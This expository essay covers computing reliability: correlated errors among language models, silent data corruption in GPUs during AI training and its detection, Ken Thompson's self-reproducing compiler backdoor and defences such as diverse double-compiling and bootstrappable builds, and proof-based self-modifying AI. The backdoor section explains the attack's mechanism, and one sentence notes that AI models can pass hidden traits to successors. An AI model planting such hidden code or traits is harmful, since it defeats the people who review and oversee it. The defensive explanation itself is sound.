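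For example, a guard in a driverless car could calculate whether the car can stop before it reaches an obstacle. A car travelling at 20 metres per second that slows by 5 metres per second every second needs 40 metres to stop. Engineers could write this calculation in a few lines of code and prove them correct. But the guard also needs data on whether there is an obstacle and how far away it is, and a car usually relies on machine learning for that. If the machine-learning model does not recognise a pedestrian, even a correctly programmed guard will treat the road as clear.

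Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledge this problem, and their remedies include a second, different perception system and several layers of defence. Adding a second trained model raises the same question that Knight and Leveson asked about students' programs, which is whether the two fail independently. If a dark coat at night is hard for both models, multiplying their error rates gives a figure that is much too low. The possibly perfect channel does not help here, because nobody can plausibly claim that a trained model is perfect. A guard that uses a different physical signal, such as radar alongside a camera, is closer to Littlewood and Miller's deliberately different methods.

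General-purpose language models are harder to guard because a guard needs a clear definition of unacceptable behaviour. For these models, Bloomfield and Rushby rely more on resilience, which means detecting failures early and recovering from them. They add that resilience does not directly apply where a failure would be irreversible.

### Do language models make the same mistakes?

Language models have made it cheap to produce many versions of a program. *Reliability via N-version programming* (The Shape of Code, 2026) reports that cost was a major obstacle to the method, because N versions cost about N times as much as one, and that people have begun to experiment with it again. Whether the method improves reliability with model-written versions depends on how often different models fail on the same inputs.

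Elliot Kim and colleagues measured something close to this in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). They compared more than 350 models, using results from two public leaderboards and a task in which models screened job applications. On one leaderboard, when two models both answered a question wrongly, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. Two models picking at random among the three wrong answers to a four-option question would agree a third of the time. Models from the same company or with the same architecture shared more errors, but the larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even across companies.

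Suppose three models vote on a question and two of them are wrong. If those two agree 60 per cent of the time, they outvote the correct model in most such cases. Otherwise all three answers differ, and the voter detects a problem. The correlation among the best models also fits Eckhardt and Lee's explanation, because as models stop making easy mistakes, more of their remaining errors fall on questions that are hard for all of them. Some of the agreement may instead come from mistakes in the leaderboard's answer key. When the key is wrong, good models will give the same correct answer and the leaderboard will count it as a shared error.

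The 60 per cent figure comes from multiple-choice questions, not programming, so it cannot predict how often programs written by different models would fail together. An experimenter could measure this directly with Knight and Leveson's method, by running the programs on the same inputs and comparing the number of coincident failures with the number expected if the programs failed independently. The experimenter could also test Littlewood and Miller's idea by asking some models to measure the angle and others to calculate the area, which would cost far less than hiring separate teams.

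## Processors that miscalculate silently, from data centres to AI training

N-version programming deals with mistakes in programs, but even a correct program gives a wrong answer if the processor running it miscalculates. When hardware produces a wrong result without reporting an error, this is called silent data corruption. In 2021, Google and Facebook (now Meta) reported that some processors in their data centres had passed the factory's tests but still made such errors repeatedly. Companies that train large AI models now find similar defects in graphics processors (GPUs). A training run can use 10,000 GPUs for weeks, so defects too rare to matter to the owner of one computer cause an error every week or two.

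### Defective cores at Google and Facebook

A modern processor has many cores, each of which can run a program by itself. *Cores that don't count* (Hochschild, Turner and colleagues, 2021) reported that Google was finding a few "mercurial" cores per several thousand machines. A mercurial core keeps running but occasionally returns a wrong result, while most software relies on a core either working correctly or visibly stopping.

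*Unreliability At Scale* (2021), a commentary on both companies' papers, quotes Google's account of how the problem came to light. A large data-analysis system began to give wrong answers after programmers changed a low-level library. The change was correct, but it made the servers use some rare instructions more often, and those instructions malfunctioned on a few machines because of manufacturing defects. Because the defects were physical, they differed from chip to chip, whereas the Pentiums all had the same flaw. But a software update can expose such defects on many machines at once.

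One core made mistakes when encrypting data and matching mistakes when decrypting it. Data it encrypted came back intact if the same core decrypted it, but turned to gibberish on any other core. A test that encrypted and then decrypted a message on that core would therefore have passed.

Facebook's example began with files missing from a database. A program that decompressed files calculated each file's size first. For some files it wrongly got 0, so it treated them as empty and did not write them. Engineers eventually traced the error to core 59 of one processor, which calculated the whole-number part of 1.1^53 as 0 instead of 156. The same core correctly gave 142 for 1.1^52.

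The program had spread its work over many cores, so the error seemed intermittent. When the engineers ran it on core 59 alone, the same inputs failed every time. The machine's logs showed nothing unusual. To find the instructions responsible, the engineers cut the code that reproduced the error from 430,000 lines to 60. By then, Facebook had identified hundreds of processors that silently corrupted data.

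In *Understanding Silent Data Corruptions in a Large Production CPU Population* (2023), Wang, Zhang and colleagues studied the processors of the Chinese cloud company Alibaba. A later version of the study puts the number of processors at more than a million. According to a summary in the blog post *Slient Data Corruption*, every processor design in the fleet was affected, and newer chips were no better than older ones. The rates in the summary imply that tests before deployment found about 90 per cent of the defective processors, and regular tests afterwards found the rest.

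The problem persists. *Silent Data Corruption by 10× Test Escapes Threatens Reliable Computing* (Mitra, Banerjee and colleagues, 2025) reports that the number of defective chips passing factory tests is at least ten times the industry's target for every type of computing chip in data centres.

### Why factory tests miss the defects

A factory test is short compared with a chip's working life. According to Meta (2022), the manufacturer typically tests a processor or server for a few hours, and the company that assembles the system tests it for a couple of days at most. Even on a single core, these tests can try only a tiny sample of the possible inputs.

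Many defects affect only some of those inputs. Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SDCs in the Wild*, examined 23 defective GPUs from the clusters of ByteDance, TikTok's parent company. One GPU multiplied 32-bit matrices incorrectly only for numbers in certain ranges. Another made errors in 32-bit but not 64-bit arithmetic, and a third did the reverse. A stress test that repeats one kind of calculation on one set of numbers can easily miss all three defects.

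The same calculation can also succeed many times before it fails. In *Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale*, Lei, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model 50 times with identical settings on a GPU they knew to be faulty, and only one run differed from the rest. When Zheng and colleagues repeated the work that had first exposed each fault, some GPUs failed every time and others as rarely as once in 100 million repetitions. Under the zero-failure bound, ruling out a fault that rare with 95 per cent confidence would take 300 million repetitions without an error.

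Temperature and workload also affect whether a defective processor miscalculates, according to *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (Ma, Pei and colleagues, 2025). *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao, 2026) adds fluctuations in power. The defects are therefore hard to study, because looking for an error changes the conditions that produce it. One of Ma and colleagues' machines seldom made errors when they paused to compare each intermediate result with a healthy machine's. When they compared results only once per training step, which kept the processors busier, they found differences at every step.

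Some chips are sound when they leave the factory and become defective later. Zheng and colleagues recorded when each fault in their sample first appeared:

| When the fault appeared | Share of faults |
|---|---|
| During testing before deployment | 25 per cent |
| Within two months of deployment | 25 per cent |
| Within six months | 10 per cent |
| Around one year | 40 per cent |

These percentages are rough because they come from only 23 GPUs, but they differ greatly from Alibaba's figures, where most faults appeared before deployment. One explanation is that the GPUs age faster because they do heavy calculations almost continuously. The manufacturer's analysis suggested that electrical stress gradually changes the resistance of the circuits until they miscalculate. Restarting the machine can hide such damage but does not repair it. After Lei and colleagues restarted one faulty GPU, it passed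 every test, but it began making errors again a month later.

Error-correcting memory offers little protection, because it preserves whatever value the processor sends, right or wrong. Zheng and colleagues found no connection between the number of reported memory errors and the number of wrong calculations, so engineers cannot use the memory's error count as a warning. They ruled out memory as a source of the errors in their sample, but Lei and colleagues found one GPU whose memory flipped a single bit without the code reporting it, which suggests that the error correction had failed.

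### How one wrong number spreads through training

A language model contains millions or billions of adjustable numbers called weights. In each training step, the GPUs run the model on some text and measure its loss, which is high when the model predicts the text badly. They then calculate the gradient, which gives the direction and amount to change each weight to reduce the loss. In a large run, many groups of GPUs do this at the same time on different texts, average their gradients, and make the same change to every copy of the model. An error on one GPU can therefore affect every copy within a single step.

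Three companies have published figures that can be used to estimate how often these errors occur. Google estimated in 2023 that silent data corruption would affect the training of its Gemini models every week or two. Meta attributed six interruptions to it during 54 days of training Llama 3 on 16,000 GPUs, or one every nine days. The most recent figures are from Lei and colleagues, who built a detection system called AEGIS and used it at ByteDance. Over 35 million GPU-hours, it found 18 incidents on 13 faulty GPUs, which is equivalent to one every eight days in a run with 10,000 GPUs.

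Meta's and ByteDance's rates agree partly by coincidence, because the companies used different hardware and counted different things. Meta counted interruptions, whereas ByteDance counted 18 incidents, only three of which caused a visible failure. ByteDance's rate also fell as engineers removed faulty GPUs, from 13 incidents in the first half of the period to five in the second.

The harm a wrong bit does depends largely on its position. Training commonly uses a 16-bit format called bfloat16, in which eight bits store an exponent, the power of two that sets the size of the number. If the highest of these bits flips from 0 to 1, the number becomes 2^128 times as large, so a gradient of 0.001 becomes about 3 × 10^35. Averaging it with the gradients from 9,999 other GPUs still leaves about 3 × 10^31. A flip in the lowest bit of the number changes it by less than 1 per cent. When Altenbernd and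 colleagues flipped bits during training, only flips in the exponent had a measurable effect on the loss.

When an error causes a visible failure, it often looks like a programming mistake. In one case at ByteDance, a GPU miscalculated a remainder that should have been smaller than the size of the model's vocabulary. The program later used this number to look up a word beyond the end of the table and crashed, although the code at that point was correct. Zheng and colleagues say that in such cases engineers often spend days or weeks searching the software before they suspect the hardware.

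### Training on machines known to be faulty

Ma and colleagues studied how undetected hardware errors affect AI training. They obtained 15 machines that a cloud company had withdrawn because of silent data corruption, paired each with a healthy one, and trained identical models on both. They made the calculations deterministic, so that any difference between the results of two paired machines had to come from a hardware error.

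In the worst case, the errors changed the gradient by 5.1 per cent of its size in a single step. When Ma and colleagues trained models from scratch, the loss on every faulty machine stayed almost identical to the loss on the healthy one, but the weights drifted steadily apart. They drifted at a similar speed on most of the machines, even though some machines made errors millions of times as often as others. Ma and colleagues conclude that the errors mainly trigger the drift. Once two runs differ slightly, ordinary training drives them further apart.

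A model with different weights is not necessarily worse. Ma and colleagues also trained an existing model, Mistral-7B, further to answer multiple-choice questions. On most faulty machines it became about as accurate as on the healthy one. Reordering the training examples on the healthy machine changed the model's answers at least as much as training on these faulty machines did.

The exception was a machine on which the loss jumped near the end of training. The resulting model got every question in one test wrong, while the model from the healthy machine got 91 per cent right. On two other machines, a similar jump came earlier and the models recovered. *Connecting the Impact of Silent Data Corruption With Different Training Characteristics*, which also used hardware with real faults, found that the damage depends strongly on how stable the training is to begin with.

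These experiments used one machine at a time. In a large run, averaging across machines would dilute a small error from one of them but would spread a very large error to all the others.

### Faults in queries and keys

Experimenters cannot choose where a faulty machine makes errors, so experiments with such machines cannot easily show which parts of a model are most vulnerable. In *TrainSDC*, Xia, Xu and colleagues (2026) instead inserted errors deliberately while training two small models, with 124 and 135 million weights. In 1 per cent of training steps, they chose one kind of intermediate result in one layer, picked 100,000 of its numbers, and flipped four random bits in each. They then measured how much the loss differed from that of an undisturbed run, both when the difference was largest and at the end of training.

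The clearest result concerned attention, the part of a model that determines how much each word draws on other words. For each word, the model calculates three lists of numbers, called a query, a key and a value. It compares the word's query with the other words' keys to get proportions that add up to 1, then mixes the values in those proportions.

Errors in the values caused some of the largest immediate changes in the loss, but these faded as training continued. Errors in the queries and keys barely changed the loss at first but left the largest difference at the end. An error that turns a value into 10^20 is far easier to notice than an error in a key, which could change the proportions in which two words' values are mixed from 0.7 and 0.3 to 0.1 and 0.9. The result is still a mixture of ordinary values, so none of the numbers looks abnormal, but the model then adjusts its weights using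 the wrong mixture.

Xia and colleagues based a protection system on this finding. It calculates the queries and keys twice and compares short fingerprints of the results. For most other calculations in the forward pass, where the model makes its predictions, the system only checks whether the numbers suddenly grow or shrink compared with those on other GPUs. If either check fails, it repeats the step.

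The backward pass computes the gradients, and errors there did similar damage wherever they occurred. In this pass the system multiplies the loss by 2^15, which enlarges all the gradients by the same factor, then divides the gradients by 2^15 before changing the weights. A gradient of about 0.001 has a 0 in its highest exponent bit, and flipping that bit would make the number enormous. After the multiplication the bit is 1, so flipping it makes the number almost zero. Flipping the next exponent bit would now enlarge the number, but by a far smaller factor.

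The system was tested on models with 0.6 and 1 billion weights, with an error inserted in nearly every one of 814 training steps. When each error corrupted 100,000 numbers, unprotected training broke down completely, while protected training ended with a loss within 0.001 of that of an error-free run. The system slowed training by 1.65 per cent on the larger model and 6.76 per cent on the smaller one.

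Their tests of the separate parts show less clearly how much queries and keys matter. When each error affected only ten numbers, checking the queries and keys did almost nothing on its own, whereas scaling the gradients removed most of the damage, so most of the harm must have come from errors in the backward pass. With 100,000 wrong numbers, no part was enough by itself.

The inserted errors also each affected a single calculation and then disappeared, so repeating the calculation always gave the right answer. But all 18 real incidents that AEGIS detected came from lasting defects in particular GPUs. If a defective GPU makes the same mistake twice, as Facebook's core 59 did with 1.1^53, the fingerprints match and the check misses the error.

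### Checksums for matrix multiplication

Training a language model consists mostly of matrix multiplication, which can be checked with much less computation than repeating it would take. Kuang-Hua Huang and Jacob Abraham published a method for this in 1984, called algorithm-based fault tolerance. It adds sums to the matrices before multiplying them, so that the multiplication also produces the sums that the result should have.

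Suppose a GPU has to multiply these two matrices:

| A | | | B | |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | | 5 | 6 |
| 3 | 4 | | 7 | 8 |

We first add a row to A containing the sum of each column, which is 4 and 6. We then add a column to B containing the sum of each row, which is 11 and 15. Each entry of the product combines a row of A with a column of B, so the top left entry is 1 × 5 + 2 × 7 = 19. Multiplying the enlarged matrices gives:

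| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Checksum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 19 | 22 | 41 |
| Row 2 | 43 | 50 | 93 |
| Checksum | 62 | 72 | 134 |

The checksum 41 is calculated as 1 × 11 + 2 × 15, without using the entries 19 and 22. It must still equal their sum, because multiplying a number by 5 and by 6 and adding the results is the same as multiplying it by 11.

If a defective circuit produces 47 instead of 43, row 2 adds up to 97 instead of 93, and column 1 to 66 instead of 62. The wrong entry must be where that row and column meet and must be 4 too large, so we can subtract 4 without repeating the multiplication. As in Hamming's code, the failed checks locate the error, but these checksums remain valid through the calculation.

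The extra arithmetic is tiny for large matrices. If both have 4,096 rows and columns, the additional row and column increase the number of multiplications by about 0.05 per cent. The overhead is higher in practice, because the GPU also has to add up the entries and keep the data it would need to investigate an error. Lei and colleagues measured an average slowdown of about 2 per cent when they checked every matrix multiplication.

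Rounding is a more serious problem. Bfloat16 stores numbers between 256 and 512 in steps of 2, so each entry in that range can be off by as much as 1. In a row of 4,096 such entries, the rounding errors typically add up to about 37, which would hide an entry that is wrong by 4. An alarm threshold low enough to catch that error would cause false alarms on almost every row.

Ma and colleagues could not reliably detect the errors on their faulty machines with checksums. Altenbernd and colleagues suspect that those faults were outside the circuits that multiply matrices. Lei and colleagues got better results by adding up the entries before the GPU rounds them. GPUs usually hold the unrounded entries in a 32-bit format, in which neighbouring numbers between 256 and 512 are about 0.00003 apart. In a test with inserted errors, checksums of the rounded entries reliably detected only errors about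 10,000 times as large as those detectable before rounding.

Checksums also cover only some calculations, because they rely on the sum of the results being equal to the result for the sum. Many operations don't meet this condition. Squaring doesn't, for example, since 3² + 4² is 25 but (3 + 4)² is 49. Some of these operations have other properties that can be used for checking. Attention's proportions for each word add up to 1, and Lei and colleagues used this to show that two sets of column sums in the backward pass must be equal. Comparing those sums also checks several earlier calculations.

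### Duplication, fleet tests and replay

Doing every calculation twice covers all kinds of operation, but it takes roughly twice as much computing. If both copies run on the same hardware, it also misses errors that repeat exactly. Most training programs already do some calculations twice, because they discard intermediate results to save memory and recalculate them later. AEGIS compares the two results, which adds little overhead and detected 12 of the 18 incidents at ByteDance. The results differed because the defects, though lasting, did not always produce the same error. Checksums and related warnings revealed the other six incidents.

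When a checksum looks wrong, AEGIS saves the data and repeats the calculation later, while the GPU waits for others to finish. It reports an error only if the repeated result differs, so rounding does not stop the training. Lei and colleagues also applied the checksums to only a sample of the calculations, which kept the total slowdown at 0.86 per cent.

Companies can also look for defective chips with periodic tests. Meta uses one system that tests machines while they are out of service and another that runs tests alongside their normal work. These tests can find a bad chip before it damages anything important, but only if they produce the conditions under which it fails. Lei and colleagues ran the manufacturer's diagnostic tests for hours on eight ByteDance machines known to be faulty, and the tests identified only two. An earlier report had put the success rate of such tests at about 70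 per cent. The tests probably did worse here because ByteDance had tested all its GPUs before using them, and these eight machines had passed.

Zheng and colleagues' system, SDCHunter, therefore repeats the actual training work that went wrong. After an alarm, such as a crash or a jump in the loss, it goes back to a saved version of the model, divides the GPUs into two halves, gives both the same data, and compares fingerprints of the results at several points. If the fingerprints differ, repeating the work on spare machines shows which half is wrong, as in triple modular redundancy. Training can resume within an hour without the suspect machines, while engineers search them for the first wrong number.

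This works only if healthy GPUs always produce identical results, which ordinary training does not guarantee. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and adds 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it starts with 100, it rounds 100.4 back to 100 twice and gets 100. If it adds the small numbers first, it gets 100.8, which it rounds to 101. GPUs normally add numbers in whichever order is fastest at the time, so Zheng and colleagues had to fix the order throughout training. They report that this had almost no effect on speed and cut debugging time by 70 per cent.

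| Method | Cost | Reported results |
|---|---|---|
| Doing everything twice | About twice the computing | Detects any error that does not repeat exactly |
| Manufacturer's diagnostic tests | Hours out of service for each GPU | Found 2 of 8 faulty machines (Lei and colleagues) |
| AEGIS: checksums, existing recalculations and repeats of suspicious steps | 0.86 per cent | Found 18 incidents; other methods later found one more faulty GPU |
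| SDCHunter: replay after an alarm | Under 4 per cent | Found 91 per cent of inserted errors |

Zheng and colleagues also report that SDCHunter found all of the confirmed defective GPUs, but this is little evidence of how many it would miss, because they confirmed the defects by replaying the work. The evaluation of AEGIS has a similar problem. Lei and colleagues looked for missed errors by repeating whole training tasks and investigating unexplained crashes, and they acknowledge that some may have gone undetected.

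Replay can also help rule out a hardware fault. If both halves of the cluster reproduce a jump in the loss exactly, the cause is almost certainly in the program, the data or the model, and replacing the GPUs would not help. In one case at ByteDance, by contrast, engineers started ten runs from the same saved model, and the loss jumped in six of them, at various steps. A mistake in the program would normally have caused the jump at the same step each time, so they suspected a defective GPU.

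## Thompson's compiler: when the tool that builds the program is corrupt

A defective processor gives wrong results by accident, but someone can also corrupt a programming tool on purpose. In his Turing Award lecture, *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, Ken Thompson (1984) described a compiler that secretly adds a back door to one of the programs it translates. Reading source code would not reveal the back door, because neither the program's source nor the compiler's contains it. Thompson had found the idea in an Air Force report on the security of an older system, Multics.

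The attack is possible because programmers usually write a C compiler in C. To install a new version, they compile its source with the old version's binary, the file of machine instructions that the computer runs. Malicious code can therefore pass from one binary to the next without appearing in the source.

### How the attack works

Thompson started with a program that prints its own source code. The program has a list of characters and a few instructions. The list spells out the instructions but not itself, because a quotation of the whole program would have to contain itself. The instructions first print the list as a list, then print the same characters as ordinary text, which reproduces the instructions. Such a program can also carry and copy any amount of extra text.

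His second step was a harmless example of information that remains only in the compiler's binary. C programmers write \n for a new line, and Thompson wanted to add \v for a vertical tab, which has the character code 11. He could not use \v in the compiler's own source yet, because the existing binary would reject it. He therefore wrote 11 in the source, compiled it and installed the result. The new binary accepted \v, so he could replace the 11 in the source with \v and compile again. The number 11 no longer appears in the source, but each binary passes it to the next.

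The attack combines these two steps. Thompson changed the compiler so that when it compiles login, the Unix program that checks passwords, the result also accepts a password that he knows. Anyone reading the compiler's source would notice this change, so he added a second one, which detects when the compiler is compiling its own source and inserts both changes again. After compiling and installing this version, he could restore the original source:

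| Source code | What the corrupted compiler produces |
|---|---|
| An ordinary program | A correct translation |
| The login program | A version that also accepts Thompson's password |
| The compiler's own clean source | Another corrupted compiler |

Thompson concluded, "You can't trust code that you did not totally create yourself." AI models can also pass hidden traits to models trained on their output, though by a different mechanism.

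Thompson tried the attack, but the corrupted compiler never left his organisation. *David A. Wheeler’s Page on Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* describes what happened. Because of a bug, the compiler grew by one byte each time it compiled itself. Its users noticed the growth and experimented until they broke the self-reproducing part, but Thompson was not sure that they ever understood what it was. A version without the bug has been public since 2023.

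### Why reviews and tests miss it

Reviewing the source of a new compiler version does not help if a corrupted old version builds it. Testing the compiler is unlikely to help either, because a corrupted compiler still translates almost every program correctly. The random programs that Csmith generates to test compilers would almost never resemble login closely enough to trigger the change.

Testing login directly is no easier. The program accepts correct passwords and rejects every wrong one except the attacker's secret password. If that password has eight characters, each one of the 95 a keyboard can type, there are about 6.6 × 10^15 possibilities, and trying them all at a million a second would take 210 years. Statistical testing also fails, because it draws inputs from the operational profile, and only the attacker types that password. A tool that measures coverage of the source could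 report that every line had run even if the back door had not, because no line of the source corresponds to the back door.

A corrupted compiler can pass a test in which a programmer uses the installed binary to compile the compiler's source and checks that the result is identical to that binary. It passes because it inserts the same corruption into the new binary. Similarly, Google's faulty core could decrypt data that it had encrypted wrongly.

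Real attackers have corrupted development tools in simpler ways. In 2015, attackers persuaded developers to use a counterfeit copy of Xcode, Apple's software for writing iPhone apps. The security company FireEye estimated that the counterfeit had added malicious code to more than 4,000 apps. The counterfeit did not need to reproduce itself, because developers installed it directly. Wheeler also quotes a programmer who spent weeks removing hidden messages from a program before discovering that a former graduate student had corrupted the compiler in Thompson's way. The story is one person's recollection, but it closely matches Thompson's lecture, including the back door in login.

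### Diverse double-compiling

Wheeler developed a test for such corruption from an idea by the programmer Henry Spencer, and named it diverse double-compiling. Let A be the suspect binary, S its source code, and T a second, unrelated compiler. In the simplest case, A is supposed to be the result of compiling S with an earlier copy of itself. The tester then does the following:

1. Compile S with T to get a new compiler, B.
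2. Compile S with B to get another compiler, C.
3. Compare C with A bit for bit.

B normally looks nothing like A, because T generates different machine instructions, which can even be for a different type of processor. But if A is clean, A and B are both translations of S, so they should produce the same output from the same source code. When a clean A compiles S, it produces a copy of itself. B should produce that same copy from S, so C should be identical to A.

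If A contains Thompson's changes and T does not, the comparison fails. The changes are absent from S and T, so they are also absent from B and C, but they are still in A.

Wheeler's first version of the method, from 2005, worked only for compilers that compile themselves. His 2009 dissertation extended it to compiler binaries built by a different compiler, by first using T to compile the source of that parent compiler. He formally proved that the method works if its assumptions hold, and demonstrated it on four compilers, including GCC and a deliberately corrupted Lisp compiler.

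The test assumes that the compiler under test, or its parent if that is a different program, is deterministic, so that the same source and settings give the same output. A compiler that writes the current time into each binary would fail the comparison even if it were clean. T does not have to be deterministic, but it must be able to compile the source. T and the other equipment used in the test must also be free of hidden code that affects the result. T may be slow, or even malicious in ways that do not affect this compilation.

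Using T for everything would just mean trusting T instead of A. With Wheeler's method, an attacker has to corrupt both compilers, and the defender can choose T after the attack or write a new one. An accidental mistake in T would usually make C differ from A and cause a false alarm, so this protection is stronger than Knight and Leveson's experiment might suggest, even though they found that separately written programs often fail on the same inputs. The test would pass a corrupted A only if T led to exactly the same hidden code in C. The main danger is therefore that T was originally built with A, or with a compiler descended from it, in which case the corruption might have spread to T.

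According to Wheeler's dissertation, *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, a match shows that the compiler's binary corresponds to its source code if the assumptions hold, but the source may still be wrong. In 2016, programmers discovered that a version of Microsoft's Visual Studio was adding calls to the programs it compiled in order to collect usage data. Wheeler notes that his method would not typically detect this. A proof such as CompCert's covers the compiler's source, not the binary made from it, so the two methods deal with different parts of the problem.

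As far as Wheeler knows, the first public use of the method by anyone else was on GNU Mes, a small C compiler. Its developers built it on three Linux distributions, each with a different major version of GCC, and got identical binaries. They later got the same result with another compiler, tcc. Wheeler considers this evidence useful, but limited because the three main tests all used GCC and the distributions share many components. A corruption that entered GCC long ago could be present in all three versions.

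### Reproducible builds

The comparison in Wheeler's method works only if building the same source twice gives the same binary. With ordinary software the two binaries often differ, mostly because the build process puts the time or folder name in the binary. Levsen (2026), in *reproduce.debian.net*, gives the definition projects now use. A build is reproducible if anyone with the same source code, build environment and instructions can recreate every specified output bit for bit.

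Most people install ready-made binaries, and even the people who build them can't be sure that the binaries match the source. Having several independent groups rebuild a program and compare the resulting binaries mainly protects against a corrupted build server, because an attacker who controls only one server cannot change the binary unnoticed. But if all the groups use the same corrupted compiler, they will all produce the same corrupted binary.

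In May 2026, the Linux distribution Debian began to enforce reproducibility. Debian's *bits from the release team* (2026) announced that the software preparing its next release would block new packages that nobody can reproduce, as well as packages that were reproducible before but no longer are. Levsen, who works on the project, explains that developers can request exceptions and that older unreproducible packages may stay for now. Success rates still vary greatly between software collections:

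| Software | Rebuilt with an identical result |
|---|---|
| Debian's next release, on 64-bit PCs | 97.2 per cent |
| Android apps from F-Droid that were reproducible when published | 78 per cent |
| Popular Python packages | 15.4 or 19.1 per cent, depending on the rebuilding tool |

The last two results come from papers summarised by Reproducible Builds (2026), the project that coordinates much of this work. In the F-Droid study, 83 per cent of 18,904 app versions published since 2018 were successfully rebuilt, and 94 per cent of those were identical to the originals. Most failures occurred because other software that the app needed was no longer available. A successful check at publication therefore does not guarantee that anyone can repeat it years later.

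For Python packages, many of the differences are harmless. The researchers wrote a tool that ignores such differences, and it accepted 60.2 and 78.9 per cent of the rebuilds that started from equivalent source. The tool makes the check more useful, but anyone who relies on the check must also trust the tool's rules about which differences are harmless.

### Building a system from a few hundred bytes

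Another defence is to avoid inheriting a compiler binary. A bootstrappable system starts from a program small enough to check by hand, called a seed, and builds everything else from source. GNU Guix, another Linux distribution, used to start from binaries totalling about 250 MB, which the project describes as next to impossible to inspect. In 2023, the project's *The Full-Source Bootstrap* announced that Guix's more than 22,000 packages now started from a seed of 357 bytes.

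The seed, called hex0, is a simple program that reads pairs of hexadecimal digits, ignores any comments, and writes the byte that each pair stands for. For example, it turns the typed digits 58 into the single byte that the processor runs as an instruction to take a number from its stack. The source of hex0 is also a list of such pairs, so a person can convert it by hand and compare the result with the seed. Jeremiah Orians (2021), who created this first stage of the process, estimated in a mailing-list message that the work would take about two days. He recommended a check of this kind because he might have tampered with the binaries himself.

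Hex0 builds a slightly more capable program, which builds the next, and so on up to a compiler for simple C. That compiler builds Mes, which is about 5,000 lines long. Mes leads to tcc, then to an old version of GCC, and finally to newer ones. The old version is needed because GCC has required a C++ compiler since version 4.8.0, released in 2013, and the early stages have only a C compiler.

Other systems now use the same approach. According to *A Full-Source Bootstrap for NixOS*, Guix was the first distribution to use it. Helsing's company blog post *Trusting trust* reports that nixpkgs, the software collection behind the NixOS distribution, starts from a 256-byte version of the seed. The StageX distribution starts from only 181 bytes.

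The trusted base includes more than the seed. In 2023, Guix still used a 25 MiB binary, about 73,000 times the size of the seed, to direct the first steps of the build. In January 2026, a developer in the NixOS chat room *Nixpkgs Stdenv* (2026) listed what nixpkgs needed besides source code and the seed: the hardware and its firmware, a running Linux kernel, and a program to carry out the build instructions. The developer added that the live-bootstrap project could supply the kernel and the build program. The project begins with a tiny kernel written in hex0 and works up to Linux. *Verifying and documenting live-bootstrap* traces the project's steps and sources so that users can review them.

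Even with a perfect seed, reviewers still have a great deal of source code to check, and a back door written openly into GCC's source would pass through every stage. But they can read that source, instead of having to trust a binary whose origin nobody can check.

None of these methods removes the need to trust the processor. Thompson warned that corruption becomes harder to detect at lower levels, and that a well-hidden change to a processor's microcode would be almost impossible to find. Wheeler thinks his method could in principle apply to hardware, but comparing two chips is much harder than comparing two files. In 2016, researchers at the University of Michigan demonstrated A2, a sabotaged processor whose malicious circuit can be as small as a single logic gate and responds only to an unlikely sequence of events. One employee at a chip factory could add the circuit. Another group has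 developed an X-ray technique that might eventually let designers compare a whole finished chip with its design without damaging the chip.

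## Self-modification by proof: Gödel machines and Löb's theorem

A self-modifying system changes its own program or builds the successor that replaces it. A compiler that compiles its own next version is a simple example. Thompson's corrupted compiler passed a back door to every later generation. A system might pass on a guarantee in the same way, by making only changes it has proved correct, as Yudkowsky (2008) suggested in *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*. This works in at least one real program, a theorem prover whose specification never changes. Löb's theorem (1955) makes it much harder for a system that has to judge whether its successor's conclusions are true.

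### The argument from chip design

Yudkowsky argued that a powerful AI's ability to remove restrictions from its own code would not give it a motive to do so. Someone who does not want to commit murder, for example, would not knowingly swallow a pill that made murder enjoyable. But an AI might still change its goals by mistake, and he used chip design to illustrate how such mistakes might be prevented. If a chip has 155 million transistors and nobody can patch it after sale, engineers have good reason to prove it correct. People choose the intermediate steps of the proof, a program fills in the details, and a simple checker verifies everything. A checked proof of ten billion steps is then as reliable as one of ten steps. Yudkowsky thought an AI might be able to invent large designs and verify them in this way, and so keep its goals stable through many changes.

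The example overstates what chip makers prove. Kaivola and Kohatsu's *Proof Engineering in the Large* describes Intel's work on the Pentium 4, which did combine human guidance with automatic checking, but verified only the unit for floating-point division and square roots. According to *Predicting Performance*, an article from the British mathematical society IMA, verification engineers cannot reason about an entire chip. Intel has also been able to patch some faults since the Pentium Pro.

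The claim about proof length holds up better, as the checking of seL4's very long proof illustrates. Hardware errors are a small exception. If a computer had a one in 10^12 chance of wrongly accepting any given step, checking a proof of ten billion steps would carry about a 1 per cent risk of such an error. Engineers could reduce that risk by repeating the check on other machines.

Proof is attractive because small risks add up over many changes. Suppose each change has an independent one-in-a-million chance of a disastrous mistake. The total risk is 0.1 per cent after 1,000 changes, but 63 per cent after a million. In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, a post introducing a later paper, Yudkowsky explains that he does not expect absolute safety, but aims to avoid adding a significant separate risk with each change. A false axiom could still be disastrous, but that is a single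 risk shared by all the changes, and people can check the axioms before the first one.

### How a Gödel machine rewrites itself

The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber had already designed a system of this kind on paper. Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, named it after Kurt Gödel, whose formulas about their own provability inspired it. The machine starts with a program that works on its task, perhaps badly, and another that searches for proofs. It can rewrite any part of either program, but only after proving that the rewrite is useful. The proofs start from axioms that people supply:

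| Subject of the axioms | Example |
|---|---|
| Hardware | The counter that holds the address of the next instruction goes up by one each cycle, unless the program jumps elsewhere |
| Rewards and costs | The total reward rises by 3 whenever a certain input arrives |
| Environment | The inputs follow an unknown probability distribution from a known set |
| Starting state | Bits 7 to 9 of the memory were 010 at the beginning |
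| Goal | Maximise the expected total reward over the machine's remaining life |

Other axioms cover arithmetic, probability and the handling of text. The axioms also describe the machine's starting state, which includes the initial program that contains them, so that program has to contain a description of itself. This is possible for the same reason that a program can print its own source code.

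The searcher runs many small programs called proof techniques. They can add to a proof only through a few fixed instructions, such as copying an axiom or applying a rule of inference to two earlier theorems. Another of these instructions records the contents of part of the memory as a theorem, which lets the machine use what it has observed. Because no other instruction can write to the proof, every theorem in it follows from the axioms and observations.

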